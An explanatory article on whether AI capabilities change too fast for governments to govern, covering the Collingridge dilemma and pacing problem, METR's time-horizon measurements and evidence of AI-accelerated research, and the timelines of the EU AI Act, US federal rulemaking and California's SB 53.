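# The speed of AI capability change as a problem for governance

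## What it means to say that AI changes too fast to govern

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems gain new abilities within months, while the laws, standards and public bodies that govern them usually take years to change. Many people who work on AI policy think AI is hard to govern more because of this mismatch than because of the choice of any particular rule. The idea rests on two earlier arguments about technology in general, the Collingridge dilemma, from 1980, and the pacing problem, which the legal scholar Gary Marchant set out in 2011. It combines several claims that can be true or false independently of one another.

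### Terms

Most of the debate concerns general-purpose AI, which the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. A model can stop being a frontier model without changing, because a competitor has released a better one. A rule about "frontier models" therefore covers different models from one year to the next.

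Capability is what a model can do when tested, whether or not anyone uses it for that. Diffusion is the spread of a capability into use by people, firms and governments. The two can advance at very different speeds, and some harms depend more on one than the other. One malicious user with access to a dangerous capability may be enough to cause a disaster, but a model that could do an accountant's work won't replace any accountants until firms adopt it.

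Governance includes more than law. Legislatures pass statutes, agencies write rules that fill in the detail under a statute's authority, and courts issue decisions. Expert committees write technical standards, which companies can usually ignore unless a law or a contract refers to them. Companies also set their own policies, such as a developer's conditions for releasing a model, and can rewrite them in an afternoon. Karanai Margan, in *The Pacing Problem Unplugged Part 1*, divides such instruments into hard law, which a state can enforce and punish people for breaking, and soft law, which depends on voluntary compliance and reputation. People who call AI too fast to govern are usually thinking of public governance through statutes, agency rules and courts.

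### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued that society can still steer a technology while it is young, but nobody yet knows enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Much of the difficulty comes from entrenchment, in which technologies come to depend on one another as they spread, until each follows a fixed path (Liebert and Schmidt, 2010, *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*).

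The motor car is a good example. In July 1908 the British MP Harold Cox asked the government to consider banning from public roads any vehicle capable of more than fifteen miles an hour on level ground. His reasons, according to Hansard (1908), the record of parliamentary debates, were dust and damage to road surfaces. Commercial Motor's *Royal Commission on the Motor Car Acts*, a trade-press summary of evidence to an official inquiry, gives dust as the chief cause of feeling against the car. Parliament could have capped the speed of every engine in the country at modest cost then, but its members were arguing about dust. Exhaust pollution turned out to matter far more, and governments put off dealing with it until, as *Social Control of Technological Risks* puts it, there were already "millions of dirty cars on the road".

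Collingridge thought there were ways around the dilemma. Genus and Stirling list his proposals, which include keeping several technical options open, making a technology's performance less sensitive to error, and preferring decisions that people can correct later. A system of many small units is easier to change than one with a few very large units tied to expensive, specialised infrastructure. Liebert and Schmidt remark that Collingridge never says very exactly what "early" and "late" mean. This matters a great deal for AI, because rapid diffusion could leave very little time between the two.

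Bengio and colleagues call a similar problem the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers may entrench measures that do not work if they act too early, or leave society exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data.

### The pacing problem

The pacing problem concerns the relative speed of technology and law, rather than the knowledge and power that Collingridge wrote about. Marchant (2011), in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, argued that new technologies are developing ever faster while the legal mechanisms that might oversee them are, if anything, slowing down. As a result, some problems fall under obsolete rules and others under no meaningful oversight. The chapter, published in Marchant, Allenby and Herkert's *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), traces the gap to lawmakers writing many statutes as though technology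 will stand still, and to legislatures, agencies and courts all becoming slower to adjust.

The American antitrust case against Microsoft shows how slow litigation can be. In 2001 a federal appeals court was judging conduct from six years earlier. The judges observed that "six years seems like an eternity in the computer industry", and that by the time a court can assess liability, the firms, the products and the market have probably all changed.

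What harm does such a delay do? Marchant and colleagues take over a list from the legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses, who identified four possible problems:

- lawmakers fail to restrict a new technology whose risks call for restriction;
- nobody is sure how existing law applies to it;
- existing rules cover too much or too little;
- the technology makes existing rules obsolete.

Only the last two involve rules that have aged badly. The other two arise where law has yet to say anything, or anything clear.

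The 2011 chapter's evidence is uneven. It offers a handful of cases, which Marchant himself calls anecdotal, and many quotations from specialists in nanotechnology, genetics and the internet who complain that law is falling behind. The quotations show that the worry is widespread, but neither they nor the cases measure the lag. Marchant also grants exceptions. In 2011 he thought it was too soon to regulate nanotechnology, and he points to the early lawsuits over silicone breast implants, in which judges and juries had to rule on safety before adequate scientific data existed. Some delay is also deliberate. Karanai Margan describes regulators who wait until a technology has matured, to avoid stifling it or wasting effort on one that fails, and he reserves the term "pacing problem" for a lag that has become unreasonable. One expert in *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a survey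 on European AI policy, goes further, calling the lag of regulation behind innovation "an old argument and not universally true".

Collingridge's dilemma and the pacing problem are separate problems. A parliament that could legislate overnight would still not know what to legislate about, and perfect foresight would not stop it from falling behind if its procedure took ten years. Carvão, Adler and colleagues note in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) that the pacing problem makes the dilemma worse in practice. Fast diffusion is a large part of the reason. Industrial technologies took years or decades to reach a mass market, which Karanai Margan points out gave regulators ample time. When a product spreads quickly, it becomes entrenched at almost the same time as evidence of harm appears.

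*The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), which is about robots and other AI systems with physical bodies, divides the work of public institutions into observing what companies have deployed, interpreting its effects, and then responding. Faster lawmaking shortens only the last step, so an agency that cannot see what is happening inside companies will still be late.

### Three claims that people run together

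"AI moves too fast to govern" can mean any of the following:

- Speed defeats any rule, whatever the rule contains.
- Speed makes mistakes in rules costlier and harder to correct.
- Speed moves decisions from public bodies to whoever builds the technology.

The claim that speed defeats any rule is the boldest and the easiest to test. Supporting it would require showing that rules of very different designs, strict and lenient, detailed and general, all failed in a fast-moving field because the technology changed, and not because of bad drafting, weak enforcement or lobbying. A single rule that kept working through rapid change would refute it. The record for technology in general already counts against it. *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews about forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds that the United States and other industrial democracies have had remarkable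 success in cutting known pollution and limiting the dangers of new technologies. Much of that success came from rules that targeted something stable. For example, a limit on a pollutant still makes sense when the engine emitting it is new, because the pollutant's chemistry stays the same.

Poor drafting causes some of the failures that seem to come from the speed of change. In 1990 the US Congress set penalties for states with too much ozone in their air, on a scale tied to the ozone standard then in force. The same law required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review that standard every five years. When the agency changed the standard in 1997, the scale stopped making sense, and long litigation followed. Marchant and colleagues present this as a textbook case of static law. But Congress had ordered the reviews that led to the change, and it could have avoided much of the trouble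 with a clause that adjusted the scale whenever the standard changed.

The bold claim that AI changes too fast to govern could still be true, for two reasons. *Social Control of Technological Risks* counts late regulation as a success only where no sudden collapse or irreversible damage occurs before the rules catch up. It also places "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities" among the hardest risks to manage, a description that closely fits general-purpose AI. Much therefore depends on whether rule-makers can find something in AI to regulate that is as stable as a pollutant.

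The more modest claim about mistakes is that rules can work, but errors in them do more damage when the technology changes quickly. The Delaney Clause, a 1958 amendment to American food law, shows how long an error can last even when the technology isn't changing quickly. It banned any food additive found to cause cancer in animals, at a time when scientists thought carcinogens were rare. Researchers soon found evidence that at least half of all chemicals could cause some cancer in animals at very high doses. Regulators tried to exempt trivial risks, but the courts repeatedly refused to let them, and Congress did not change the statute until 1996.

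The faster the use of a technology grows, the more harm such a delay can do. Suppose a rule contains an error, the harm is proportional to how widely people use the technology, and correcting the error takes *T* months. If use doubles every *d* months, then by the time of the correction it is 2^(*T*/*d*) times what it was when the error appeared. Over a two-year correction, use doubles if the doubling time is two years and grows sixteenfold if it is six months. Testing the claim on real cases means measuring how long each correction took, how much use grew in that time, and whether the growth made the correction harder. The claim would be weaker if products whose use grew quickly proved easy to fix, as software that a developer can update remotely might be.

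Unlike the other claims, the claim about who decides could hold even if every rule were sound and every company behaved well. Karanai Margan describes firms, such as the ride-hailing company Uber, that deliberately enter a business where the law is unclear or hostile, grow quickly, and then turn their customers into a lobby, so that regulators find them too big to ban. Design choices can have a similar effect without lobbying. Carvão and colleagues cite the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig's argument that a technology's architecture regulates people by shaping what they can do with it, and that such design choices may escape legislative scrutiny. The worry is that a company that sets its own limits may not be accountable to anyone outside it, meaning that it has no duty to explain its conduct to a body that can question it, judge it and impose consequences.

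The evidence would be a record of who decided whether to release each model, which tests it had to pass and which uses to block, and whether a public body could have refused in time. It would be harder to show that speed shifted these decisions to builders, because their money, expertise and private information could also explain the shift. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that firms with concentrated interests influence rule-making more than scattered consumers do, and his argument applies at any pace of technical change. A fair test would compare fast and slow technologies in similarly concentrated industries, or one industry before and after its technology sped up.

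A government that tries to avoid one of these problems can run into another. Waiting to avoid mistaken rules, for example, leaves the decisions to AI developers. Marchant and colleagues quote a 2003 analysis from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in which Steven Popper described the choice as either responding faster, at the risk of ill-considered action, or accepting that government becomes less relevant.

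The claims also call for different remedies. If speed defeated every rule, only slower development would help. If speed mainly makes mistakes more harmful, rules that officials can revise quickly would ease much of the problem. If it shifts decisions to developers, a quicker agency helps only where it also has the power to overrule them. Marchant saw the same two basic options, slowing technology down or speeding law up, and judged from history that slowing technology was highly unlikely. Tekla Emborg, in Verfassungsblog's *The EU's Pacing Problem* (2023), responds that policymakers can do both, and that they give up a useful option when they dismiss slowing technology out of hand.

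### Speed, acceleration and unpredictability

"Fast" can refer to the speed of change (how much changes per month), its acceleration (whether that monthly amount is rising), or its unpredictability (whether anyone can say what comes next).

Rapid change is easiest to govern when its speed is constant. An agency that needs two years to revise a rule relies on information that is two years old, but at a constant rate the technology will have changed by about the same amount each time. The agency can learn the size of the error and allow for it, or hire enough staff to shorten the delay. If change accelerates, neither remedy lasts, because the same delay leaves a wider gap at each revision. A review schedule that suited the technology when lawmakers set it then becomes too slow.

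Whether a technology is accelerating depends partly on how its growth is measured. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of the chip maker Intel, observed that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling every year, a figure he later revised to every 18 to 24 months. Something that doubles at regular intervals accelerates in absolute terms, because each doubling adds more than the last, but its percentage growth rate stays constant. Several of Marchant and colleagues' examples of accelerating technology are of this kind, such as a count of scientific journals that doubled about every fifteen years over two and a half centuries. The growth rate in their patent figures does rise, from 1.99% a year between 1883 and 1959 to 7% between 2004 and 2005, but comparing a single year with a 76-year average gives only weak evidence of a trend. Rapid change can also be predictable. The pattern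 Moore observed held for decades, long enough for a regulator to have planned around it.

Unpredictability makes a technology hard to govern, whether it changes quickly or slowly. Collingridge's dilemma requires only that a technology's future development, as he wrote, "cannot be foreseen in any detail". With AI, even the pace of change is uncertain. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress between now and 2030 will slow or level off, continue at its recent rate, or accelerate dramatically, for instance if AI systems begin to speed up AI research. They also call present capabilities "jagged", because leading systems do well at some difficult tasks and fail at simpler ones. Even a regulator who knew the overall rate of progress would therefore not know which ability was coming next. More staff and shorter procedures help a slow agency, but they do much less for one that cannot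 tell what its next rule should cover. Such an agency needs early information from developers and powers it can hold in reserve.

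## How fast AI capabilities are changing

The best-supported claim about the speed of AI progress is a narrow one, that the length of software tasks leading models can complete has been doubling every few months. This trend holds up when outsiders reanalyze the data. There is weaker evidence that progress sped up again during 2026, and that it did so because AI is helping to build its own successors. AI companies keep much of that evidence private.

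### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known measure is the time horizon, which comes from Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit that tests frontier models. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes the method behind METR's chart up to May 2026, which used 228 tasks related to software engineering.

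1. Software engineers attempt each task against the clock, typically about four attempts per task. An automatic scorer decides which attempts succeed, and the geometric mean of the successful times becomes the task's length. For 29% of the tasks METR had no valid measurement, for example because too few people succeeded, and used an expert's figure instead.
2. Each model receives the same instructions and works on the task alone, several times over. The same scorer marks the results. How long the model takes doesn't count.
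3. For each model, METR fits a curve relating the chance of success, *p*, to the task's length in minutes, *t*. The equation is log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *a* − *b* log₂ *t*, where *a* is higher for more capable models and *b* is how steeply success falls each time the task doubles in length.
4. METR reads off the length at which *p* is one half. At that point the left side of the equation is zero, so log₂ *t* = *a*/*b*, and the time horizon is 2^(*a*/*b*) minutes.

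GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, has a time horizon of about four minutes. This means it completes roughly half of the tasks that take a person four minutes, regardless of how long the model takes.

METR then plots each model's horizon against its release date. METR does not use the dates to fit the curves, so the method does not force the points into an exponential pattern. Nguyen and Fithian criticise other parts of the method but do not dispute the pattern.

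### From seven months to less than four

In March 2025, when the best time horizon was about an hour, METR reported that horizons were doubling every seven months, or growing about 3.3-fold a year. On 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year. They found that public models now reach up to 27 hours, more than three working days, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. Over the two years that an agency might need to correct a rule, horizons would grow about elevenfold at the old rate and a hundredfold at the new one.

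The faster rate was already visible at the start of the year. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about an earlier revision of the task suite, put growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It also predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, because developers could not keep expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts, as rapidly once it took up a sizable share of their computing budgets. By November 2026 METR's figures showed neither this slowdown nor a further speed-up, so the horizons of public models seem to be growing very quickly at a fairly steady percentage rate.

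ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human task times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were much less certain, because a systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such an error would not change the doubling time, because it multiplies every horizon by the same amount. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger engineers, which would bias the trend. The recorded times for long tasks would then be too short, and recent growth would have been faster than it looks.

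The same proportional increase in time horizon can also reflect different gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. A model whose horizon goes from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon goes from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both horizons grew tenfold. Leading models passed through the 2-to-30-minute range between 2023 and early 2025, so the similar difficulty of those tasks can't explain the rapid growth since then.

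The newest and longest tasks have a different weakness. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the human completion times in the new suite are mostly estimates. Measuring them is expensive because having two people attempt each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of skilled work. The 27-hour figure therefore deserves less confidence than the older, shorter horizons. The 3.6-month figure will also be off if the estimates are less accurate for long tasks than for short ones.

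Other measures also show that progress has sped up, at least in some fields, since developers began training models to reason at length. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, found acceleration on three measures, all focused on programming and mathematics. A fourth, a machine-learning benchmark called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration, but it had too little early data to be conclusive. Programming and mathematics are well suited to reinforcement learning because computers can check the answers, so the speed-up may be smaller in other fields.

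### AI's part in building AI

Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their more capable successors, could accelerate progress because each better model would shorten the wait for the next. Some of the early evidence for it consisted of code counts and staff surveys, which are poor guides. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported in *When AI builds itself* that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It added that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) judged that the company's staff survey gave little evidence about the risk from automated research, partly because of its small sample, framing and coarse questions.

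METR later got a much closer look when its staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

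METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

The main public evidence that AI progress has accelerated is Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR added other developers' models, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would overstate its acceleration, or that Anthropic may tune its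 models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

Counting unreleased models makes a large difference to how fast AI progress appears to be. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, with public models alone, one could still argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. That argument is hard to maintain when Anthropic's internal models are included. Leaving out unreleased models may also be why METR's time horizons for public models show no further speed-up during 2026. A government that tracks only released models could miss an acceleration for months.

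METR guessed that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but said this estimate was substantially uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation, but thought factors other than AI had helped start the acceleration in late 2025.

Readers cannot check the 80% figure. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to keep out "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the project, writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the missing material includes METR's reasons for crediting AI with the speed-up. METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks is also missing, so readers have to trust its statement that it saw none. METR says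 that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The size of the speed-up matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a factor of two. The company reaches it when overall progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. In August Anthropic told the public that the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and conceded that the true figure might exceed it. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. By early November Anthropic was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra thought it had already done so. A confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 can't settle the disagreement because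 it includes values on both sides of two.

Cotra also explains why doubling the pace of progress would take much more than a twofold boost to researchers. Capability grows through more training compute and better methods. If each used to supply half of the growth and compute keeps growing as before, total growth doubles only if methods improve three times as fast (0.5 + 1.5 = 2). Finding better methods takes both research labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, so that output varies with the square root of each, tripling output with the same computing power requires nine times the labour. Cotra's range is four to nine times the labour, rising to perhaps ten because each discovery takes more work than the last. Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold boost, but METR has previously found that people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

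*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) describes a loop in which better models supply more research labour, which produces more research and, in turn, better models. A twofold speed-up shows that the loop has some effect, but not that the process would keep accelerating, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still weaken the loop.

AI also remains much worse at some parts of research than at others. In October 2026, Owen and Bye asked AI agents to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen (*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). With thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, the best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's performance gain. The test covered only one technique, but the result suggests that AI can speed up a research team considerably while still needing people to supply many of the ideas.

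Google DeepMind, like Anthropic, has reported an effect of this kind. On 29 November 2026 its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities and credited it with speeding up launches, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The lab had released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, adds that Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process runs without people.

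Google's four launches in five weeks don't establish that its models are improving faster, because a company can release models more often without improving them any faster. An executive's account of what caused recent gains is also weaker evidence than a measured index, so Google's case for acceleration is much weaker than Anthropic's.

### What the measures leave out

Time horizons and capability indexes mostly cover tasks with a checkable answer. Much valuable work, such as choosing which research question to pursue, has no such answer. METR's November update therefore added some tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models graded philosophical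 arguments and did worse than people. The models are improving. METR rated the newest, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". But METR has only a few such tasks. Nobody can yet give a doubling time for judgement, and METR researcher Matt Putz expects trends on these tasks to remain hard to establish.

A 50% success rate is also far below what most employers would accept. In METR's equation, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time is the 50% horizon multiplied by 2^(−1.39/*b*), where 1.39 is the natural logarithm of 4. If *b* were 0.7, for example, a model with a 27-hour horizon would have an 80% horizon of about 7 hours and a 99% horizon of about 17 minutes. For some kinds of misuse, though, a 50% rate is more than enough, because an attacker who can try again after each failure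 needs only one success. Five independent attempts, each with a 50% chance of success, produce at least one success about 97% of the time.

Results at work are weaker still. In November OpenAI reported that its models do worse on real tasks from its own employees than on the checkable tasks in METR's original suite. The author and investor Ramez Naam estimated the gap using internal data from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Faisal reports that Naam put the real-world horizon at 80% reliability at about 9 minutes for Google and 16 for OpenAI. Extrapolations from METR's chart gave roughly 5 and 11 hours, which are 33 and 41 times higher. People disagree about what the gap means, and Naam's OpenAI figure includes an adjustment, but a gap this large still makes it unsafe to read METR's chart as a forecast of which jobs AI can do, even before accounting for the time firms take to adopt a new tool.

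How dangerous a capability is also depends on who can use it, what safeguards surround it and what else an attacker would need. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A large improvement in writing software may add little to some dangers, while a small improvement can matter a great deal if it supplies the one step that people could not manage alone.

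## How long it takes to make and enforce a rule

The EU's main AI law, the AI Act, will take more than seven years to go from proposal to full effect if its current timetable holds. California's SB 53, a much narrower law on frontier models, took less than one year. More than half of the difference comes after the vote, while committees write technical standards and companies prepare to comply. Faster legislatures would therefore remove only part of the delay, and most of the steps also have benefits that a faster procedure might lose.

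### What each stage protects

The first delay comes before anyone drafts a rule, while officials are still finding out that there is a problem. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* proposes measuring how long a change in the use of AI takes to become reliably visible, and how long institutions take to respond after verifying it. A new enforceable duty or a formal review would count as a response, but a public statement or a preliminary consultation would not. A regulator could do well on both measures and still be far behind, because companies may report only a small share of what they deploy.

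Officials then gather evidence, which protects the public from rules whose costs exceed their benefits. A US agency planning an economically significant rule estimates its costs and benefits and sends the draft to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, part of the White House budget office. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, examined twelve rules that had gone through this review. Its report *Federal Rulemaking* (2009) found that ten had changed during the review, about half of them in the wording of the rule itself. The review therefore does more than delay rules, though the changes do not always improve them.

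Next, the agency usually publishes the proposed rule and invites comments. According to GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026), courts and others credit this step with better rules, fair treatment of the people affected and political accountability. In 2012, GAO found that agencies that had issued rules without first inviting comments often asked for comments afterwards, and frequently amended or finalised the rules in response. Agencies writing AI rules badly need the information that comments provide, since developers know far more about their own models than any official does, but inviting comments also gives developers a chance to lobby.

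Legislatures gather views through negotiation. In the EU, the European Commission proposes a law, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, must agree on one text. Negotiation lets people who would lose from a rule try to change it, and the final vote gives the rule a democratic authority that an official's decision lacks.

Statutes often leave the technical detail open. The AI Act, for example, requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust, and relies on expert committees to turn that into tests and procedures. A company that follows an approved standard can presume that it complies, so it knows how to meet the requirements before it spends money on a product. A compliance period then gives it time to redesign products it already sells, which it built lawfully under the old rules.

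Enforcement takes time partly because an accused company has a right to see the evidence and answer it. Before a case begins, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act, gives the EU's AI Office up to four months to tell a national authority whether it will take up the case. Courts can later check that officials stayed within their powers. This protects companies and individuals from arbitrary punishment, but litigation alone can take years, as it did in the Microsoft antitrust case.

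### The EU AI Act

The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, and the Act's duties take effect in stages. The later dates come from European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026.

| Date | What happens | Months since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force | 39 |
| 2 February 2025 | The first bans apply | 45 |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models apply | 51 |
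| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties | 63 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems apply | 79 (originally 63) |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI built into products apply | 87 (originally 75) |

The bans cover practices such as social scoring. High-risk systems include software for sorting CVs and for credit scoring that can prevent someone from getting a loan, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page.

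Part of the early delay improved the law, because Parliament and the Council added the chapter on general-purpose models during the negotiations. If the EU had finished in eighteen months, it would have adopted the Act in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and would probably have had to start amending it almost immediately. The duties in that chapter are now among the first to carry penalties. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) describes their enforcement date as the moment Brussels became the world's top AI regulator.

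The later delay is harder to defend. In May 2023, before the Act became law, the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for high-risk systems by April 2025. They missed that deadline and then a second one in August 2025. The first harmonised standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, 41 months after the request, and committees are still working on the rest. National governments were also late in setting up the authorities that would supervise companies. The amendment gives both delays as reasons for postponing the high-risk duties, because companies would otherwise have had to comply without an agreed way to prove it.

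A similar problem may affect general-purpose models. By October 2026 the Commission had not asked anyone to write standards for them. The Commission points developers to a code of practice, but as European Parliament Research notes, only a company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply.

The EU took about eight months to postpone the AI Act's high-risk duties, compared with 39 months for the original Act. Digital Policy Alert dates the Commission's proposal to 19 November 2025. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records a first set of amendments on 26 March 2026 and a final vote on 16 June. The new regulation entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first of those duties would have started.

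The comparison makes the faster procedure look better than it is, since legislators find it easier to agree on a later date than on a new system of regulation. But the amendment also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of real people without their consent, and that ban took effect on 2 December 2026, only about a year after the Commission's proposal. Bans can start sooner than most high-risk duties because companies don't need a harmonised standard to know what to stop doing.

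Legislators also had to choose between a fixed starting date and one that depended on progress on standards. According to Leaseurope, a trade association for the leasing industry, the Commission wanted to link the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of standards, with 2 December 2027 as the latest start for stand-alone systems. Parliament and the Council made that the fixed date instead. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*, its announcement of the final vote, presents legal certainty as a benefit of the new law. Companies now know when the duties begin, but the EU has given up the chance to start them earlier, and it could face the same dilemma in 2027 if the standards are late again.

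Postponement also has a longer-lasting effect. If the first unit of a high-risk system goes on sale before the starting date, its maker can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. The extra sixteen months for stand-alone systems will therefore increase the number of exempt products. The exemption may matter little for software that developers rebuild often, but it gives companies with older systems a reason not to change them significantly.

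In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) argues that the amendment's changes are more cosmetic than real and mainly give the EU more time. She objects that the original Act requires too much of high-risk systems, and a later starting date doesn't change those requirements. Even for people who support the requirements, the postponement is useful only if the standards bodies and national governments finish their work before it ends.

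### Federal rules in the United States

American agencies have little data on how long they take to make rules. When the Government Accountability Office (GAO) studied the question in 2009, it had to reconstruct the histories of 16 significant rules, chosen at random from four agencies. The rules took about four years on average, ranging from about one year to nearly fourteen. GAO warned that the sample did not represent all agencies or all rules.

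A later study by the campaign group Public Citizen found that an economically significant rule took somewhat less time, about two and a half years, though the Environmental Protection Agency took almost four (Legal Planet, *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking*, 2016). Public Citizen counted from when a rule first appeared on the government's regulatory agenda, so it left out any earlier work. Rules that began with an advance notice, in which an agency asks for views before proposing anything, took more than four years. Legal Planet points out that the notice may slow the process down, or agencies may use it mostly for difficult rules. A first federal rule on frontier models would probably be difficult too.

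The law requires very little of this delay. A rule normally can't take effect until at least 30 days after publication, or 60 days if it is a major rule, which usually means it has an economic effect of at least $100 million a year. Agencies can also skip the proposal and comment stage when they have good cause, as in an emergency. Between January 2013 and January 2025, they issued 128 of 1,177 major rules without prior notice. Outside the pandemic years, GAO counted between two and ten such rules a year. Most of the delay therefore comes from research, analysis, drafting and review, and it is hard to tell from the totals how much of that work was useful.

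An agency also needs a statute that authorises its rule, and Congress takes time to pass one. Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, a study from the FutureTech group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and its partners, examined 684 federal documents about AI. They give three examples of provisions that took more than a year to go from proposal to enactment:

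- 435 days for a section of an act against human trafficking, which deals with changes to the systems and processes involved;
- 445 days for an act setting up AI training for officials who buy goods and services;
- 664 days for a research fellowship in hydrology, with AI as one possible topic.

None of these laws regulates an AI developer, and little harm came from AI advancing while Congress considered a hydrology fellowship. The figures come from chosen examples, so they can't be used to estimate the average. They also stop at enactment, before any agency has written a rule, and leave out every bill that failed. By the autumn of 2026 Congress had not passed a general law on frontier developers, so the most relevant interval, the time it takes to pass such a law, is still unknown.

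Hung and colleagues contrast such delays with OpenAI's release of GPT-5.1 less than 100 days after GPT-5. The comparison is a poor measure of how far the law has fallen behind, because a new version number can mark a large or very small improvement.

### California and New York

State legislatures have moved faster. California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, 359 days after its introduction. It requires large frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. Companies could prepare in about three months because they mostly had to write documents and set up reporting, and they did not have to wait for a standards committee.

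The process looks slower if the count starts with Wiener's earlier and more demanding bill, SB 1047, which he introduced in February 2024. Newsom vetoed it that September and asked a group of experts for advice, and their June 2025 report helped shape SB 53. California took almost 23 months to get from the first bill to the first enforceable duty. The failed bill was still useful because it gave legislators a detailed argument about what a law on frontier models should contain.

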